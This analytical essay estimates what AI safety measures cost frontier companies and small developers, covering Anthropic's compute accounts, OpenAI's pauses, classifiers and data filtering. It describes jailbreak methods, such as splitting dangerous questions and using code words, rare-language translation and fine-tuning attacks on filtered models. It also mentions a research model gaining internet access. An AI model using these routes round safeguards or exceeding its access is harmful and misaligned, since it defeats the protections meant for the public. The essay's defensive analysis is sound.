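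Laws also take time. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. In September, Kitson reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the end of the year and that President Trump had dismissed warnings of existential threats as fabrications. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, as Parekh notes in a later post, but Trump can still veto their bills. A company that relies on a future law to make mitigation affordable must still decide how much to spend on it until that law takes effect.

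### China and other rivals outside the rules

Companies that share limits are still at a disadvantage to rivals who aren't bound by them. If US companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the US companies lose their lead, and the world may get equally dangerous AI from developers outside US jurisdiction. One reason Amodei gives for rejecting a pause is the need to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

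Suppose US companies are eight months ahead, both countries are progressing at the same speed, and a US law then halves the speed of American research. If China's speed didn't change, it would catch up after 16 months. It would reach every level of capability on the same date as before, eight months after US companies would have reached it without the law. A slowdown only in the US can therefore delay dangerous AI by no more than the US lead. It would also make the companies that obeyed it less competitive while it lasted.

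The AI Futures Project replies that the slowdown would also hold China back. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and they could steal only what American companies had already developed. Suppose this slowed Chinese progress by a quarter. China would still be the first to reach the level of capability that US companies would have reached in 24 months at full speed, but it would take about 43 months. The delay would be 19 months instead of eight. How much Chinese progress depends on American models is uncertain, and the quarter is only an illustration.

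In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) accepts that the American lead is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing.

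Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but would keep the limits on selling it advanced chips. If those limits work, they let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead. Parekh describes Huang, whose company makes the chips, as having opposed Amodei on China all year. The two governments have begun to cooperate, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A shared cap would probably require much closer cooperation, with foreign auditors allowed to inspect data centres.

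The China objection is weaker against cheaper measures. A US rule that added 1% to every company's costs would hardly change the race with China, and it could still stop American companies from undercutting each other on tests and safeguards. The case for an international agreement depends on how much developers must slow down to mitigate harm, and Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about that.

### Small companies and regulatory capture

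The same rule can burden a small company more than a large one. If logging, audits and legal advice cost $30 million a year, they take 0.3% of a $10 billion research budget but 30% of a $100 million one. A rule meant to leave the large companies' competitive ranking unchanged could drive a small one out of business.

A cap on the share of compute used for capability research adjusts to a company's size, but the company needs another use for the rest of its chips. OpenAI could use them to serve ChatGPT's customers. A charity that builds models but sells nothing has no customers to serve, and much of its work on building a safer model could count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's broad definition. The cap might then leave most of the charity's chips idle, even though it was meant to protect such work.

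Shared limits could exempt developers below some level of compute or capability. According to 李, the planned standards body would do this, using benchmarks to decide which models to assess. But a threshold recreates, on a smaller scale, the problem of developers outside the limits. A company just below it can move faster than its regulated rivals, and as training methods improve, it can build more dangerous models without crossing a compute limit. A capability threshold avoids that loophole but requires someone to test small developers' models.

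Leading companies also have a commercial reason to support rules that their competitors would find harder to follow. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic already does both, so these requirements would cost it less than they would cost a rival that had done neither.

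Even a rule that burdens the leading company can benefit it. Suppose a cap halves the speed of research at both the leader and a rival that is catching up. The rival now needs twice as long to draw level, and meanwhile the leader can use its spare chips to sell its better model to more customers. Some people in the industry similarly worry that the planned standards body could exclude open-source developers from decisions about standards they may later have to meet.

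The rules could still reduce harm. A speed limit, for example, can entrench Anthropic and still give every company time to test its models. But the companies' support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is fair, and it matters who sets the thresholds and pays the auditors. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation can change those incentives. He objects to letting the industry police itself. The White House accord does little to address that objection because each company chooses and hires its own auditor.

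## How much mitigation costs a frontier company

A careful developer's need for shared limits depends on how much money and progress it gives up for its precautions. A large company can spend 1% of its revenue on them whatever its rivals do, but it probably can't give up a year of progress unless they do too. Many of the public cost figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares.

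### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes explains that the figure covers only research and development, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. It also excludes salaries, delays and refused business, which aren't compute. For example, ten people reading a model's transcripts for signs of deception may use very little compute.

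In the same week, research driven by AI systems took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research too.

The labels are rough because Anthropic assigned them on a best-effort basis, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The company told investors that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it probably had no routine accounts to draw on. Small changes in labelling would change the safety share a lot. If Anthropic had counted a twentieth of its other research compute as safety work, the share would have been nearly 11%. This is one reason Dean and Larsen want auditors to check such figures.

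Data from a single week is also weak evidence, because the share can change while the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose safety researchers always use 600 chips. Their share of research compute is 6% when the total is 10,000 chips, 4% when a big training run raises the total to 15,000, and 8% when the run ends and the total drops to 7,500. An average over a year would be far more informative. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

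Gan cites estimates that research took up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these don't separate safety from other research. For Google DeepMind, even total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a best guess that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, with the rest going to cloud customers and to products such as recommendation systems.

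Another approach is to count what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a strong downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's output. The post adds that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. Publication counts are also a poor measure of compute, because one paper can take a thousand times as many chips as another.

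According to Gan, Anthropic's filing shows $5.56 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of the year. If the other 73% all went to research and development, and safety took 6% of that, then safety compute cost about $244 million that quarter (about 2% of revenue), or roughly $1 billion a year. The true figure could well be lower, because the 73% includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models.

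### Anthropic's ability to pay

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. It grew 47% from the second quarter, compared with 144% growth the quarter before. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had returned to an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the loss at $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and linked it to $5 billion of short-term compute.

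Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic is profitable mostly because they use different measures. Sacra reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.5 billion, for the quarter in which Anthropic made its operating loss. The adjusted figure excludes roughly $3.1 billion of costs, such as stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

Mowshowitz also calls Anthropic profitable, but because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. He dismisses a loss of about $80 billion in its accounts because it comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz was writing before Anthropic published its third-quarter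 operating loss, so his claim conflicts with that loss less than it seems to.

A company's ability to fund the next year's mitigation depends more on its cash than on any of these measures of profit. Paying staff in shares costs the other shareholders, who then own a smaller share of the company, but it doesn't use up cash that could fund safety research. Over a longer period the operating result matters more, because a company can't sell new shares forever.

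Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Zinner, using the final prospectus, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale after fees. Added to the $131 billion it already had, that makes about $248 billion, less whatever it has spent since. About $12.5 billion of the new money replaced financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already conditionally promised, so the new money added somewhat less than $117 billion to Anthropic's resources.

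Rijo counts $895.4 billion of commitments against this, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's cash covers little more than a quarter of them, so the rest will have to come from future revenue or new investors. The company can easily meet the $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months.

Tripling safety compute from $1 billion a year would cost another $2 billion, less than 1% of the cash. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice in one quarter, so it could presumably rent some more for safety too. The real obstacle is that it could also use those chips to serve customers or speed up capability research.

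If demand for Claude fell sharply, Anthropic would still owe large sums for chips it had ordered years in advance. Cutting safety research wouldn't cancel those bills, only free the chips for customers, who might not want them in a slump. As Gan notes, Anthropic warns in its filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. In such a year cash would be scarce, but spare chips might be plentiful, and giving them to safety researchers would cost the company very little. The pressure on safety compute is probably greatest when business is good and customers would pay to use every chip.

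### Raising safety's share to 20%

If a company with 100 units of research compute raises safety from 6 units to 20 by taking the difference from its other research, that other research falls from 94 to 80, a cut of about 15%. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was also for a fifth, though of a different total.

A growing company soon makes up this loss. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, and Gan finds that Anthropic's compute spending rose at the same rate in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the time it takes for other research to get back from 80 units to 94 is

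ln(94/80) / ln(4) ≈ 0.116 years, or about six weeks.

From then on, the compute available for other research stays six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. The lag is longer if compute grows more slowly, as the table shows. The threefold growth rate is Epoch AI's estimate for the world's total stock of AI compute in 2025.

| Safety's share rises from 6% to | Compute grows 4× a year | 3× a year | 2× a year |
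|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.5 weeks | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 33% | 13 weeks | 16 weeks | 25 weeks |

Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which is close to the share in the last row. Even that share sets a company back about three months at the present rate of growth. Epoch AI doubts that the leading companies can keep up this rate for many more years, because they would run out of compute to take over from others. If growth slows, the same safety share would set a company back further.

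The six-week lag would build up gradually, because the company's models also depend on research it did before the change. By the formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, a company with the same staff and 15% less compute does capability research about 7% more slowly. If its compute never grew, it would fall nearly four weeks further behind every year. If its compute quadruples each year, it is about three weeks behind after the first year, and the gap then grows towards six weeks but never exceeds it.

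How much six weeks matters depends on how close the rivals are. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the recent rise at about 14 points a year, or 1.6 points every six weeks. The pace may be higher now. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. At 20 points a year, the score would rise 2.3 points in six weeks.

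When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, it beat the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by five points. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of about four months, so Anthropic could have lost six weeks and still set a record. But eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. A six-week delay would therefore have left Anthropic in second place for most of the last weeks of autumn.

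A difference of about two points is also smaller than the error in the scores. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Customers are unlikely to notice a gap too small for the index to detect reliably, but they may well notice which company released its model first.

These sums treat all 94 units as capability research, although some of that compute surely goes to other things. They probably overstate the lag by assuming that none of the extra safety work makes models more useful. They also leave out two things that could increase the lag. The company would have to move researchers to safety to make good use of the chips, and if a better model speeds up research on the next one, a small early lag could grow. The example also assumes that rivals carry on as before and that all the chips come from research rather than from serving customers.

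Six weeks is also about how long Anthropic has already agreed to delay pretraining its next model. The two delays aren't quite the same, but a company that can survive one can probably survive the other.

### Taking the chips from customers instead

A company could free up compute for safety by serving fewer customers instead of cutting capability research. Gan's model compares the two options over an 18-month "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. The model has a single company, which begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

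The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds up with each month that a capable model is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability, however slowly it happens. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all the risk that comes later. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by 36%, since

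½ + ½ × √(14.8/5) ≈ 1.36.

A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible under two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company during a longer delay.

Taking a chip from capability research reduces risk 25% more than taking one from customers, because slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But slower research also hurts customers, because it delays both better models and the end of the takeoff period, when the company no longer needs its chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers.

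If customers can use all the freed chips at once, they lose 68% more from a chip taken from research than from one taken from their own service. The extra safety isn't worth that extra loss, so customers should give up the compute. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, they lose about 6% less from a chip taken from research, and capability research should give up compute too. Customers become the better source once they can use more than 63.5% of the company's compute after the takeoff period.

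In the main case, Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% probability of catastrophe. Raising safety's share of compute to a steady 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, reduces this to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early reduces it to 51%. The company then begins with over a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% about halfway through the growth in capability. Early work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against nearly all the danger, and customers lose less while the models are still fairly weak. If the probability starts at 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

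None of this delays capability research. If the model were right, a company could remove about a third of the danger without falling behind its rivals. The next table shows what happens when customers give up more, assuming they can later use all the freed chips.

| Service customers give up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if research may slow too | Longest delay to any capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
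| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | almost none |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 1 month |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 3 months |

Slowing research adds almost no benefit at first, but it becomes worthwhile as customers run short of compute and losing each additional chip hurts them more.

The threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. If customers' satisfaction levels off faster as they get more compute, the threshold can rise above 100%, which means capability research should always give up some compute. The same is true if research starts with more than about 64% of the company's compute, because each chip taken from a larger pool slows research less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that Anthropic should slow capability research to make room for extra safety. If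 Gan is right, the painless version of the policy doesn't suit Anthropic, the company that has published the most useful accounts. However, the 73% includes compute for free users, so the research share could be below 64%.

The results also depend on how well safety research works, which Gan had to assume. The AI Futures Project judged that a much more careful approach would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore follows from that judgment and is not evidence for it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan lets the danger continue beyond that period, one of the steady policies with the same limit on lost service leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

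A worse problem for judging what a company can afford is that the model leaves out money. Customers lose "services", but the company loses no revenue. Cutting their share of compute from 45% to 35.2% removes more than a fifth of the capacity that serves them. A proportional drop in Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $3.7 billion, more than six times its operating loss. Anthropic could have recovered some of that by raising prices, but some customers would then have left for rivals. The model represents rivals only through the 12-month limit, and the company's stock of chips grows at the same rate no matter how much service its customers lose.

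Gan also mentions that the calculations compare only certain families of policies, so a better policy may exist, and that they don't show whether dividing compute works better than another kind of rule, such as a ceiling on risk.

### Safeguards on products

Engineers have made at least one expensive safeguard cheap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that overhead limited how widely Anthropic could use the first Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly screen for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the second version adds only about 1% to the compute cost.

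| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Chips needed to do the work of 10,000 unprotected ones | 12,370 | about 10,100 |

The two refusal figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the first is an increase over the unprotected model and the second is a rate from a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, on a million harmless requests, the first comes to roughly 3,800 extra refusals and the second to roughly 500.

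The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. Some attackers still got through by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, and others by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. Anthropic's researchers responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It more than halved successful attacks but used 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute with the two-stage design described earlier, whose first check needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations the model already makes while writing its answer.

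In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak (a method that works on many different questions). Anthropic was testing its own product, and new attacks will no doubt appear, but the protection improved while its cost fell by more than 90%.

The saving is also large in dollars. If Anthropic spent 27% of its second-quarter compute bill serving paying customers, that came to $1.5 billion. A safeguard that added 23.7% would cost about $356 million a quarter, and one that added 1% would cost $15 million. The difference of about $341 million is more than the $244 million estimated above for all of Anthropic's safety research compute. Research that makes mitigation cheaper can therefore pay for itself, at least when the company would otherwise have used the expensive version.

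Dean and Larsen's example of a frontier company may be a little pessimistic for this reason. In it, safeguard classifiers use 4% of all compute and serving customers uses 19%, so the classifiers add about 21% to the compute for serving customers. That overhead looks closer to that of the first version of the classifiers than the second, although a company also has to watch for other kinds of misuse, such as hacking and fraud.

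OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the cost of the compute it covers, so using it on a tenth of the company's compute would raise the total compute bill by about 2%. Monitoring may become cheaper, since checking everything closely at first can show which activity needs only a quick look.

Some safeguards cost a company money by driving away customers rather than by using chips, as Anthropic's data retention rule for Fable may have done. Mowshowitz's account of the weak third quarter doesn't separate customers who left over data from those who preferred another model. Each 1% of third-quarter revenue was $170 million, so a data rule that drove away 2% of Anthropic's business would cost more than the company's estimated spending on compute for safety research. The 6% figure would not include that lost revenue.

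### The cost of OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks in August. The second ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* that during the second pause it had stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

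The sources that describe the two pauses don't give the cost of either, but a ceiling can be calculated. Epoch AI reports that Greg Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, research compute cost about $68 million a day. Leaving all of it idle for the pauses' combined 25 days would have wasted $1.7 billion, or 3.4% of the year's compute budget.

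The actual waste must have been much smaller, because some training and testing continued during the August pause. In September, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it had plenty of other uses for any chips it could move out of research.

Lost time is harder to value. If progress on Epoch AI's index runs at 14 points a year, 25 lost days amount to about one point, too little to show up in a model's score. The lost time doesn't seem to have put customers off either, judging by the company's growth in late August among the businesses that Ramp tracks.

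Without the pauses, though, OpenAI might have released its model first. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about a week after Fable 5.2. If the pauses delayed Astra by their full 25 days, OpenAI would otherwise have released it in the second half of October and had the best public model for two or three weeks. The pauses may not have delayed Astra at all, since the company could have made up the time or had other reasons to wait.

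Anthropic also tells investors that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up. Like OpenAI, it can calculate its chip spending during a delay much more easily than the sales it missed.

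## What developers with small budgets can afford

Anthropic's safety research used roughly $244 million of compute in one quarter of 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reported that EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, had less than $3 million to spend in total for a year. EleutherAI can't just do what Anthropic does on a smaller scale, because many precautions, like the audits discussed earlier, have a fixed cost.

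A hypothetical $5 million programme to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network would use 0.05% of one developer's $10 billion budget and 25% of another's $20 million budget. Both developers would have to hire the same kinds of specialist and work through the same questions, however many users their models had.

Other costs are lower for smaller developers. A classifier that adds 1% to the compute for each request costs very little when there are few requests. A small developer may also need fewer tests, since a model far behind the frontier can rarely help an attacker more than the models already available. But many small developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back.

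### OpenAI's years as a charity

OpenAI received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is about $34 million a year. Its backers had announced $1 billion of funding when it started in 2015, and journalists later wrote as if the charity had the money. Axios' *How a Silicon Valley nonprofit became worth billions* (2023) described $1 billion of donations, and Fortune (2019) described a $1 billion endowment.

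OpenAI's mission helped it hire researchers for less. Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But OpenAI still paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, and Fortune put the computing bill for a system that played the video game Dota 2 in the millions of dollars.

In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in compute and staff in the coming years, and that it had decided to grow much faster than planned. It set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called even this petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. Donors giving $34 million a year would have needed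 about 29 years to match Microsoft's investment.

OpenAI was right about the cost of staying at the frontier. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost $4.6 million and training a later OpenAI model cost over $100 million. The donations OpenAI received in an average year as a charity would have paid for GPT-3's training seven times over, but would have covered only a third of the cost of training the later model. Neither figure seems to include salaries or failed experiments, so the charity would have run short even sooner.

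Donations on that scale couldn't have kept OpenAI at the frontier for long. It's less clear whether donors would have given more, and OpenAI had a reason to stress how much it needed investors, since it was justifying a decision to take them. OpenAI wanted the billions to build larger models. It didn't argue that safety research had become too expensive for a charity. A charity that trains small models or studies other people's models needs far less money.

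### Nonprofit and public developers today

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a useful comparison with OpenAI because it began a year earlier with a similar mission and comparable funding. Its founder, Paul Allen of Microsoft, endowed it with $125 million. Ai2 is still a nonprofit and still publishes open models, called OLMo, but much of its work is on tools that companies have little reason to build, such as one that detects illegal fishing. Ted Schmitt, a senior director there, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Ai2 can leave some work to companies, which have the money for it. He thinks companies leave gaps in areas including ethics, safety and access for poorer countries.

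EleutherAI has retreated further from building models. Its founders wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released without its source code. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, says it no longer tries to build the largest open models because others with far higher budgets do so. Even the roughly $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending on training was double EleutherAI's annual budget. A venture capitalist once offered EleutherAI $100 million if it gave up its charitable status, but it refused. It now studies how models reach decisions and maintains training data that other researchers use.

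Switzerland's Apertus project trains a fairly large model. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus* lists the project's main funders as the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which provided over 10 million chip-hours, and the board that oversees the federal universities. The telecoms company Swisscom also contributes. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $18 million at an illustrative price of $3 an hour.

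The Apertus team did much of its mitigation before training began. It removed toxic text and personal information from the data, along with pages whose owners had opted out of AI training. It also used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word. After training, the researchers ran standard safety tests and checked by hand for problems such as help with weapons and false medical claims. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified a delay.

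HarmBench is a standard test of whether a model will help with harmful acts when asked directly or with jailbreaks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran it on their own model and many others. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | Developer | Direct requests | Jailbreaks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 10.3% | 36.2% |
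| OLMo 2 32B | Ai2 | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European research consortium | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 13.1% | 10.1% |

The three models from public and nonprofit developers did better than Meta's and Google's, though those companies have far more money. A small budget therefore doesn't prevent a developer from teaching a model to refuse obviously harmful requests. Some of the difference may come from ability, since a weaker model is more likely to give an answer too poor to count as help. Because all six developers published their weights, anyone with modest skills can train the refusals away.

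For that reason the Apertus team didn't try to make the model resist jailbreaks. It left this to the organisations that run the model, which can add their own filters. This saves the developer money but shifts the cost to those organisations. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, reports that the project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments. If each needs its own safeguards, the total cost could easily be higher than if the developer had been able to build them in once.

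The team also couldn't test every language. Apertus was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages and on conversations in 149, but the multilingual safety test covered only 12. The model's scores varied little among those 12, which is encouraging, but they are weak evidence of its safety in other languages. Translating a harmful request into a less common language is a known way to get past a model's refusals.

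Small developers may also know little about how people use their models. Apertus had been public for a year when its researchers made a deal with the Swiss company Proton to put version 1.5 in Proton's AI assistant. According to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026), this gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Until then, they had depended on outsiders to report problems. OpenAI and Anthropic can look for misuse in their customers' requests, though this reduces the customers' privacy.

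The project's strict data rules also have a drawback. Two people who work with Apertus told Ibrahim that using only open data somewhat lowers a model's quality, and another estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A company trying to win the race described earlier could not accept that lag. But Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The lag matters much less to the canton of Ticino, for example, which uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

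### Removing dangerous material before training

Filtering training data is one of the cheapest precautions supported by good evidence. If a model is never trained on text about a dangerous subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject from the beginning, whereas a model trained only to refuse still has the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* with a team from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

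The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They searched every document for words on a list, and about 91% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. In the full version of the filter, they then used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove. A cruder version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total.

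The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost less than $9,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Even EleutherAI could afford that, although the figure excludes the researchers' time and the experiments needed to design the filter. Apertus was trained on 27 times as much text, so filtering it the same way would take about 79,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of the chip-hours used in its main training run, plus the cost of adapting the filter to other languages.

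The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics. When they judged each answer without seeing the other choices, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, while people can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred.

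O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many. Their attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at the same price. An attacker would have more trouble finding the text. The researchers used an existing collection of about 24,000 documents, part of a set of data and tests that had cost over $200,000 to make. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

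Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Another technique, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics after training, and it helped against this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The experiment also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about whether a stronger model could work out the missing knowledge.

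Filtering also doesn't seem to work well against bad behaviour in general. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in few documents, but that a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with crimes, from almost any text.

Hacking may be closer to the second case. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from which it had tried to remove some hacking ability. Moonshot removed security-related material from later stages of training and kept ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot is a commercial company with far more compute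 than EleutherAI, but a small developer could copy the method.

Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often each version took control of the program within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results for both versions and two other models.

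| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model was still excellent at hacking. It also scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test, so Moonshot probably didn't give up much that customers would pay for.

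One reason for the small effect is that hacking overlaps heavily with programming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot didn't set out to train the model to hack, and that the skill grew with more training on broad sets of tasks that included security. Timing may be another reason. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 already knew. A developer that builds on someone else's open model, as many small ones do, is no better placed than Moonshot, because it also starts with what that model already knows.

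DeepSeek's open model scored even higher, so attackers had a slightly better free tool anyway. Moonshot can fairly say that its release didn't raise the highest hacking ability available in an open model. But if every developer aims only to stay just behind the leader, open models will keep getting more dangerous at the leader's pace.

### Sharing the cost

Small developers can reduce a fixed cost by sharing it. Suppose $4 million of the hypothetical $5 million testing programme is spent on designing the tests and $1 million on running them. If 20 developers share the design cost equally, each pays $200,000, plus $1 million to test its own model. For a developer with a $20 million budget, the cost of testing falls from 25% of the budget to 6%.

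Much of this sharing already happens for free. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to pay the $200,000 for their biology data because other researchers had published it. The Apertus team used Llama Guard, a safeguard model that Meta gives away, to judge whether answers were toxic. ROOST, a nonprofit that began in 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI and other technology companies, develops open-source safety tools. It helped OpenAI release two open safeguard models that year.

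Every developer that relies on a shared tool may inherit its errors. The Apertus researchers recorded a case in which an existing tool wrongly marked a response as toxic. Attackers can also study a published safeguard or use a published dataset, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their own attack. The team decided not to release the documents its filter had removed.

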